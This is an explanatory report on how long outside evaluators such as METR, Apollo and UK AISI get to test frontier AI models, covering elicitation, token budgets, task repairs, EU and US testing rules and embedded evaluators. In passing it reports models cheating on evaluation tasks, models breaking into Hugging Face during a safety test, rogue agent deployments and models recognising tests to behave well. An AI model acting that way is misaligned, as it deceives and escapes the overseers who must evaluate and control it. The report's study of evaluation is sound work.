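| Claude Opus 4.6 | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test | Only with enough days to build new experiments |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Whether OpenAI's assurances were true | No |
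| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its time horizon | Partly, by repairing the tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a better-behaved successor is evading detection | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The upper limit of its abilities | Partly, by building harder tasks |

The only plain "yes" is the April 2025 entry on elicitation for o3. In the 2026 cases, extra days would have been useful mainly for making new tests. The difference may be because METR and Apollo now see more of a model's reasoning and get more information, or because the models have become too capable for the existing tests. Seven entries from two evaluators are too few to tell.

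Evaluators are better placed than anyone to describe these limits, but they also want more access. METR takes no payment, so it would not earn fees from longer evaluations, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let it analyse their internal incidents and safeguards. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" and wants tests during training. If either group finds testing before release inadequate, that finding also supports its own proposals.

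An incident a week before the Axios article supported Hobbhahn's argument. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test, and a longer testing window just before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

There are reasons to believe the evaluators' complaints about short windows. METR doesn't complain every time. It was satisfied with a low-risk conclusion on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after two weeks, which an organisation trying to show that it always needs more time would have avoided. The complaints are also specific enough to check, such as the one that o3 was tested with simple scaffolds. On Sonnet 4.5, the developer made the same complaint as the evaluators.

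The need for approval has the opposite effect. METR says that OpenAI's reviewers were meant to look only for confidential material in its reports, and that METR did not change its conclusions or soften its tone in response. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, although METR signed off on the final text. A complaint about time in such a report is more believable because it got through review by the company it embarrasses. But a report with no complaint is weak evidence that the evaluator had enough time, particularly if Chan is right that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers.

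None of these evaluators said how many more days they would have needed, or how much the results would have changed. METR expected o3 to score higher with more effort, but did not say whether the model's time horizon would rise by a few minutes or several hours.

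## Measured effects of more time on test results

METR did not say how much o3's score would have risen with extra effort, but seven months earlier it had measured such a gain on OpenAI's o1-preview. That model was one of the first "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

### Four days of work on o1-preview

METR had access to o1-preview from 3 to 9 September 2024. With METR's first scaffold, the model scored well below GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. After METR's staff spent four days adapting the scaffold, o1-preview matched the best publicly available model. An evaluator with only a day or two would have reported that o1-preview was worse than GPT-4o at working on its own.

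Those four days took up most of a seven-day window, and METR still could not set an upper bound on what the model could do. It cited the model's strong reasoning and planning, the large gain from a little scaffold work, and the many remaining failures that looked fixable. The score was therefore a lower bound, and it is unknown whether more days would have raised it much.

Some of the work probably stayed useful after the testing period ended. METR originally developed Triframe, one of its two main scaffolds, for o1-preview, according to its February comparison of scaffolds (METR, 2026). Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the best-rated one. METR later used Triframe to measure GPT-5, so an evaluator may need to do much of this work only once for each new kind of model, rather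 than at every release.

The same comparison suggests that o1-preview was an unusually favourable case for scaffold work. METR tried Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. When METR resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's simplest scaffold on Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe on GPT-5 in only 14.5%. The companies had surely put far more than four days into these products, with no visible benefit on METR's tasks. However, they designed the products for people who check in on the work, and no one does so in METR's tasks.

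On other tests, a better scaffold raises scores a lot. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Top scaffolds for this benchmark often use extra computing and separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. They come from a public leaderboard, so the 29-point gap is closer to what a whole community can achieve than to what one evaluator can achieve in a week.

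Extra elicitation can also inflate a score if staff tune the scaffold on the same tasks they use to calculate it. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

Elicitation has no natural end, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes matching the effort of a motivated attacker, but acknowledges that the right amount of effort is an open question. Attackers can keep trying for as long as a model is available, so any testing period before release covers only the beginning of what they might do.

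Evaluators who have more time to test a model do not necessarily spend more time on elicitation. METR spent only about one workday on elicitation for each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested, even though the models were already public and no launch date limited its work. METR listed this as a limitation. Staff time was presumably the constraint.

### Repairs to the tests

Debugging an evaluation can change its result substantially. Leaving seven faulty tasks out of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised the model's time horizon by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes.

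The higher figure may be too high, because METR looked for faults only among failed runs. Its corrections could therefore only raise the score, and any unfairly easy tasks stayed in. Removing the seven tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed. The increase was also small compared with the margin of error.

METR made larger changes to its task suite after these models were public. In January 2026, it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and revised another 53 (METR, 2026). It then remeasured 14 models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, o3's from 94 to 121, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. The time horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

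METR had also changed its testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. With the new software, o3's result fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR attributed a relatively small share of the revisions to the software and most of them to the new tasks and to chance.

GPT-5's result rose 55% even though METR had the model for 23 days before release, the longest window with a published duration. Another week with the model would have closed this gap only if METR had spent it writing and checking tasks, and METR could do most of that work without the model.

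A fault in the analysis can also go unnoticed for months. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its statistical model that, once corrected, cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when it counted only tasks that had never been public. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. METR needed time and its saved results to find these problems, but not access to an unreleased model.

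### Larger token budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each attempt. Attempts with a higher limit take longer to run, so a short testing period could lower a model's score by forcing evaluators to stop attempts early.

This probably made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. METR estimated these gains by counting every run still unfinished at a given token count as a failure. It had set the limit as high as 32 million tokens because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens for each action. In its February comparison, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

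The likely explanation is that these models could solve only fairly short tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens needed for a task rises roughly with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A model that fails most tasks longer than three hours will solve few that need tens of millions of tokens, so a bigger token budget would do little to improve its results.

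Hacking tests give a very different result. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the institute and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the institute's later work, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. That sevenfold increase is far larger than the effect of METR's seven faulty tasks.

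*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table compares the upper end of each benchmark's usual budget with the larger budget in the study. To put the gains on a common scale, the last column divides each one by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget. This is a rough calculation from the published averages.

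| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
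| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench seems small mainly because its usual budget was already close to the larger one. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

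McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models' scores mostly kept improving. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, and METR's 5-million figure from November 2025 is probably out of date for current models.

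Some of the gains depend on the test's rules. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but 9.3 points when they did not. Evaluators can set these rules before they receive a model, and should match them to the danger they are testing for, since a hacker usually learns whether an attack worked but someone following a model's medical advice may not learn whether it was right.

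More tokens do not help every model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly used up its token budget on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but had negligible gains from much larger budgets, possibly because it used the tokens unproductively. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports diminishing returns, with a plateau for models from every release period it examined.

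joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, describes the reverse experience at METR. Staff expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to level off as they allowed more attempts, but the scores kept rising. This may not contradict the plateaus. A single RE-Bench attempt does typically level off, and the gains came from making many attempts and keeping the best. That works because the model can see its score on these tasks as it goes.

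A model may also stop long before its budget runs out. On PostTrainBench, where models get ten hours to train another model, several stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to do better. Raising the limit alone doesn't help in such cases, so evaluators have to find a prompt or scaffold that keeps the model working.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out. It cites a UK AISI hacking test in which ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

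### What fits into a window

One time-horizon estimate typically takes at least one to two weeks from set-up to final checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The roughly 1,000 runs, six per task, should take about a day, but staff often have to restart some because the software breaks or tasks need fixing.

The running time depends on four numbers:

running time = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt ÷ tokens per minute

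METR's 2025 suite had 170 tasks, and *METR Time Horizons*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the usual number of attempts per task as about eight. At 5 million tokens per attempt, the total is 6.8 billion tokens. If the developer allows an assumed million tokens a minute, the runs take 6,800 minutes, or 4.7 days without a pause. The table applies the same rate to other jobs, including UK AISI's 71 short hacking tasks.

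| Job | Total tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks, 8 attempts, 5 million tokens each | 6.8 billion | 4.7 days |
| The same, run again after a bug in the model | 13.6 billion for both | 9.4 days for both |
| 170 tasks, 8 attempts, 32 million tokens each | 43.5 billion | 30 days |
| 7 repaired tasks, 8 attempts, 5 million tokens each | 280 million | 4.7 hours |
| 71 hacking tasks, 5 attempts, 50 million tokens each | 17.8 billion | 12.3 days |

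Rerunning a few faulty tasks takes an afternoon, but a fault in the model means rerunning every task. Suppose an evaluator has seven days and needs one to connect the model and one to write the report. A full pass at 5 million tokens just fits in the remaining five days if the runs continue through the weekend and nothing breaks. If the developer then announces a bug in the checkpoint, the evaluator needs more than eleven days in total.

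These figures are upper limits, because many tasks are short and a run ends when the model finishes. For example, the 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs that METR checked for cheating could have used 12.3 billion tokens at 32 million each, which would take 8.6 days at the assumed rate of a million tokens a minute. But METR collected its main results after the bug notice of 12 November, and OpenAI released the model on 19 November. So METR's runs must have stopped well short of the limit on average, or its connection must have been faster than assumed.

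Token prices are a smaller obstacle for tests of this size. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600. A higher rate limit would shorten the work proportionally, so a developer could save an evaluator more than two days on the 4.7-day job by doubling the limit.

Faster connections help less when one attempt is a long chain of steps. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI allows three attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The Decoder reports that one attempt at a very large task ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Nineteen days is longer than nearly every access window with a published duration. An evaluator can run many attempts in parallel, but adding machines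 does not make any one of them finish sooner. As models take on longer work, evaluators will need more calendar time to complete a single attempt.

### When the tests or the reviewers run out

Test results need human review. OpenAI's playbook gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose estimated time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when successes that METR's reviewers had identified as cheating were excluded. More reviewers could have done this work faster. However, review cannot always settle the estimate, and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol still depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

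The tests now limit many results. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated" weeks after its release.

UK AISI's hacking tests have the same problem. In its narrow suite, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When a model passes almost everything on a small budget, repeating the tests with a larger budget or a longer window can't show how much more it could do.

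The measurements suggest the following remedies:

| Limit on the result | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold does not suit a new kind of model | o1-preview | Days with the model, or set-up advice from the developer |
| Single attempts take weeks | MirrorCode | Calendar time |
| A late bug affects the checkpoint | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Calendar time, or a faster connection |
| Budgets stop attempts too early | UK AISI's hacking tasks | Computing power, and time to use it |
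| Cheating inflates the score | GPT-5.4 | Staff to review the runs |
| Few runs show the model's reasoning | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Deeper access |
| Tasks are faulty or too easy | METR's task suites | Better tests, mostly built between evaluations |

More time can partly replace some of the other remedies. A small team can review more runs in a month than in a week, and a slow connection eventually delivers as many tokens as a fast one. But more time does not give evaluators access to hidden reasoning, and it helps with saturated tests only if evaluators have the staff to build new ones.

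Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives comparable evaluators different amounts of time to test the same model. McFadyen and colleagues varied the resources available to the models, not how long people worked on them. The o1-preview case followed a single team, with no comparison team given less or more time. Charnock and colleagues' case for at least 20 working days is therefore plausible but untested, and it is unknown how much evaluators would gain from having a month instead of a week. A fair experiment would also have to separate calendar time from labour, for example by comparing four people working for one week with one person working for four weeks.

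## Testing periods set by rules, standards and government agreements

Charnock and colleagues take their benchmark of 20 working days from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A standard written by evaluators uses the same number, and a US executive order of June 2026 offers the government up to 30 days. These numbers show how much time their drafters thought appropriate, not how much evaluators get.

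### The European Union's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs say the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. They wrote the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, so a developer can decline to sign it and comply in another way.

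Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers that sign to give the teams that evaluate their models enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives 20 business days or more only as an example of what is "appropriate" for most risks and methods.

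Signatories therefore must provide adequate time, and the 20 days are only an example. Charnock and colleagues overstate this when they write at one point that the Code "requires" 20 days for most evaluations. The example still matters somewhat, because the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. Read literally, the example means that most evaluations need four weeks or more, and a developer that allowed five days would need a reason for treating its case as unusual.

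The Code is less clear about what has to happen during the 20 days. The listed work includes designing tests, and a team can do much of that before it receives the model. A developer could argue that two weeks of preparation and two weeks of access add up to 20 business days. The Code also sets no number of days for the final checkpoint. Developers do not have to repeat earlier parts of an assessment that are still appropriate, so tests of an earlier checkpoint may count.

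### In-house teams, external evaluators and exemptions

Appendix 3.4 applies to both in-house teams and external evaluators. Signatories must arrange external evaluations in addition to their own, however long their own testing lasts, and must provide time for them on the same terms. The Code therefore gives no basis for assuming that external evaluators need less time than employees.

A developer can go without external evaluation of a particular risk in two cases:

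- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that is already on the market or has been through the full assessment.
- The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer can use the first exemption only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would materially raise it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been a borderline case. METR called it a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, but measured a time horizon about a fifth longer. GPT-6 Astra could hardly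 have qualified for cyber risk, since it was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level.

The 20-day example also doesn't apply to the quick checks that developers run during training, before the full pre-release assessment. Signatories choose what triggers these checks, such as a certain amount of computing or a new group of users, and can use automated tests that don't meet the appendix's standards.

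The Code also requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report describing the access and other resources they gave to in-house teams and external evaluators. Appendix 3.4 lists time among these resources, so the AI Office should learn how long each group had, a comparison missing from most system cards. The public may not learn this, because a published summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

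The report also comes too late to lengthen a short testing period. Developers can submit it as late as launch day, and those acting in good faith can submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

External evaluators get more time after release and can use it to build tests they had no time for earlier, although the public is already using the model by then. Signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the released model, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

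### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These penalties enforce the Act, so missing the Code's 20-day example is not an offence in itself, but a very short test could help show that a developer had failed to assess its risks properly.

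The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit.

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report dated 21 October, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

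The office has not settled how long evaluators should work inside a developer. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, the office asks experts what duration would be appropriate and whether such evaluations should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic.

### The AEF-1 standard and the reasoning behind 20 days

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. As quoted by miclchen, it says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel".

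That condition makes AEF-1 narrower than the Code. It would cover a new generation of models, or perhaps a familiar model with a major new ability, but not a routine update. Under the Code, 20 days is the default, and developers have to justify treating a model as similar to an older one. A developer could more easily defend a short test under AEF-1 when it is unclear whether a model is new enough to meet the condition.

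Neither passage breaks down the 20 days or cites a measurement. Both link the time to the stages of the work, which is sensible, but the same reasoning would equally support 15 or 30 days. The Code's chairs say that the chapter involved difficult trade-offs and went through several rounds of drafting, with comments from developers, civil society and independent experts, so the figure may be partly a compromise. The fact that both documents give the same figure adds little support, since one group of drafters may have taken it from the other.

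Figures from past evaluations do show that a competent team could fill the time. In this rough schedule, the steps follow one another and the developer announces a bug in the model halfway through:

| Step | Working days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the model | 1 | Assumption |
| Adapt the scaffold | 4 | METR's work on o1-preview |
| Run all the tasks | 5 | 170 tasks at a million tokens a minute |
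| Run them again after the bug | 5 | The same |
| Read the runs and write the report | 5 | What remains of the 20 days |

Without the bug, 15 days would be enough, and a team could save more time by letting tests run over weekends or reading early results while later tests run. A team that had to invent a new kind of test, as Apollo would have had to for Claude Opus 4.6, might need much longer than 20 days.

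The figure may also be going out of date, since the 19-day MirrorCode attempt alone would take up most of a four-week window.

### Recorded windows against the benchmark

None of the 15 evaluations with a duration in the earlier table reached the 20-weekday benchmark. The median was five weekdays, and the longest was METR's evaluation of GPT-5, at 17. For the median evaluation to meet the benchmark, the developer would have to give access three weeks earlier or launch three weeks later.

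Most of these evaluations took place before the rules could be enforced, and five were of models released before the Code existed. Testing periods were still short for models released in September 2026, after enforcement began. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which is 15% of the benchmark, and METR had ten business days with each of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is half the benchmark.

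Apollo's three days of testing do not prove that OpenAI, which has signed the Code, broke its commitments. Apollo tested for deception and sabotage, which the Code classes under the risk of loss of control. Another team, inside or outside OpenAI, may have tested for that risk for longer, and OpenAI did not say how long Astra's other external evaluators tested. OpenAI could also argue that three days were enough for Apollo's automated tests, but Apollo gave the limited time as one reason to conclude little from the model's good results.

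### The US offer of up to 30 days

The American figure comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would use the classified process to decide which models are covered.

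Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get early access. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the 30 days replaced a 90-day review that the administration had considered. The developer can also ask whether a model is covered and help the government choose the partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

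Thirty consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the order's maximum is about the same as the minimum that the Code treats as normal. A two-day testing period would fall far short of the EU's example for evaluators, but would be well within the "up to 30" days that the order offers the US government. An upper limit protects developers from a long wait but doesn't guarantee testers any time, especially when taking part is optional.

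The framework also has a narrower purpose than the Code. It covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and developers give early access to the government and then to the trusted partners. The order doesn't require those partners to include safety evaluators, so a developer could take part fully without giving METR or Apollo early access. It also doesn't commit the government to using its access for safety tests. Much of the rest of the order concerns finding and repairing weaknesses in computer systems, and officials could use a covered model for that instead.

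OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026. Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days would end when such a preview begins, which may be weeks before the public can use the model. The order leaves unclear whether the government would keep its access during the preview.

GPT-5.6 was a forerunner of the framework, because its preview came before the framework was due on 1 August. If the government's access began on the day of the order, it had lasted at most 28 days by the end of June. Officials may have had the model earlier under CAISI's existing agreements.

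The Information reported in November 2026, in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", that the administration would not disclose details about its AI testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the government has received under the framework, or how long it had access to each one.

Developers may feel pressure to take part even though the framework is voluntary. Mondaq expects it to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds that developers can do little to challenge a decision that a model is covered, since the record is classified and the order defines no standard. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that ten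 days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Under such pressure, a developer might well offer the full 30 days, but the length would depend on officials' discretion rather than on how much time a test needs.

State laws set no testing period either. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also focuses on safety plans and disclosure. A developer could comply with both after a one-day external test, provided it described its assessments honestly. Congress has passed no law setting a minimum testing period.

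### For and against a fixed minimum

A binding minimum testing period would address the dependence that Lawrence Chan described, because evaluators would no longer have to ask for time as a favour. A company that waits four weeks for an outside test may now lose ground to a rival that waits four days, but if every company had to wait, none would fall behind by testing carefully. Evaluators could also plan their staffing, which is difficult when a model arrives at a few days' notice.

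The case for a minimum testing period is weakest on how long it should be, because nobody has compared a month of testing with a week on the same model. A legislator who chose 20 days would be relying on judgement alone. A minimum also guarantees only time, and evaluators who have a slow connection or cannot see the model's reasoning may learn less in 20 days than a well-supported team learns in ten. The Code addresses this by listing access, information, computing power and staff alongside time.

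The easiest objection to meet is that four weeks of fresh tests would be wasteful for a model that differs from its predecessor only in tone or speed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access, with prompts and replies only, might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and deeper access a large jump in ability. A rule could vary testing time in the same way. However, someone would have to decide whether an update is minor before anyone has tested the model properly. Under the Code, the developer makes that judgement first, using quick benchmarks that might miss a change in behaviour such as a new tendency to cheat.

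Delay is a more serious drawback. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks apart. Four weeks of testing after the end of training would take up 40% of that interval. It would also delay the model's benefits, including any improvement in safety over the version it replaces. But testing can start well before release, as METR's did with Mythos 5.2, so outsiders can examine a model at length without delaying its release. If a minimum testing period included time spent on suitable checkpoints, it would mainly require developers to share those checkpoints sooner.

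That solution is hard to apply when models change during testing. If the 20 days can start on any checkpoint, a developer could meet the rule with a version that behaves quite differently from the one it releases. If evaluators must spend all 20 days on the final checkpoint, every change restarts the 20 days, including changes that make the model safer. A developer that learned of a flaw on day 18 would have to either fix it and wait another four weeks or release the model with the flaw.

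Without a restart, evaluators may be unable to test repairs properly, as happened to UK AISI with OpenAI's repaired safeguards for GPT-5.5. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring a long testing period on a representative checkpoint and a few days on the final one, enough to repeat the most important tests and check any repairs. The Code already takes a somewhat similar approach to released models. If a developer deliberately changes a released model enough to undermine its earlier safety case, the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing the change, but can reuse the parts of its earlier work that still apply.

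## Evaluators given months inside the developer

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to staff, records and unreleased models, whether or not a launch was near. A minimum testing period, by contrast, still ties outside testing to a launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares the longest-lasting form of this arrangement with the resident inspectors that US regulators use in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Unlike those inspectors, who have a legal right to be there, embedded evaluators need the developer's agreement.

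### Harms that come before the final checkpoint

Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late for some of the worst harms. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models arose much earlier in development, so Apollo says no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. A misaligned model could also do damage while only employees are using it, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. The amount of damage would depend partly on the company, including how staff respond to an alarm. By the time outsiders get the finished model, it may recognise their tests and behave well for that reason.

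More days with the final checkpoint would do little about any of this. Apollo's work on scheming shows why. Apollo lists four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently about a model:

- Training did not reward it for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.
- It never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- Staff would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

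An evaluator with only the finished model can check the claim about tests, and part of the claim about reasoning if the reasoning is visible. The evidence for the other two claims is in training data and usage records, which the developer keeps.

The Hugging Face case supports Apollo's criticism of late testing more than it supports embedding evaluators. An embedded evaluator would have prevented the incident only if they had examined the right test, or the controls around it, at the right time. Final tests are also still needed to check the version the public will get.

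### Three trials between February and August 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. That is 21 weekdays, one more than the EU's example of 20, though METR had four companies to assess in that time.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI development was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public facts could be published, and released a joint report on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed. The deadline wasn't tied to a launch because the exercise assessed companies rather than a particular model.

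METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make these deployments highly robust against security measures. METR expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the evaluation in late 2026.

The joint report didn't need the companies' approval, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and each could redact or anonymise what it had supplied. METR objected to redactions only when they seemed important. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR disclosed these compromises and stands by its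 conclusions. Because of the compromises, readers can't use the report to tell which of the four companies carried the most risk.

In March, one METR employee also spent three weeks (about 15 working days) at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the employee found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An outsider with access only to the model would probably never have found it, even with far more time.

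METR's next visit shows that evaluators can be on site and still be limited in what they can examine. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI agreed to more visits, for a total of six days, so that they could clear up questions and address weaknesses in drafts of their report. The extra time helped them correct the report, but they still could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also still had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

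### The September pledges and METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their work would include checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices and assessing both how it trains models and the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

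Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories, according to Anthropic, pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could partner with an evaluator without giving it the access an employee has.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions of certain sensitive material. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. These other evaluators get less access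 than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

### What METR concluded with more information

METR's best-known review of Anthropic that month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal risk report. The reviewers worked under terms agreed before the October announcement and did not use the new access. They called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

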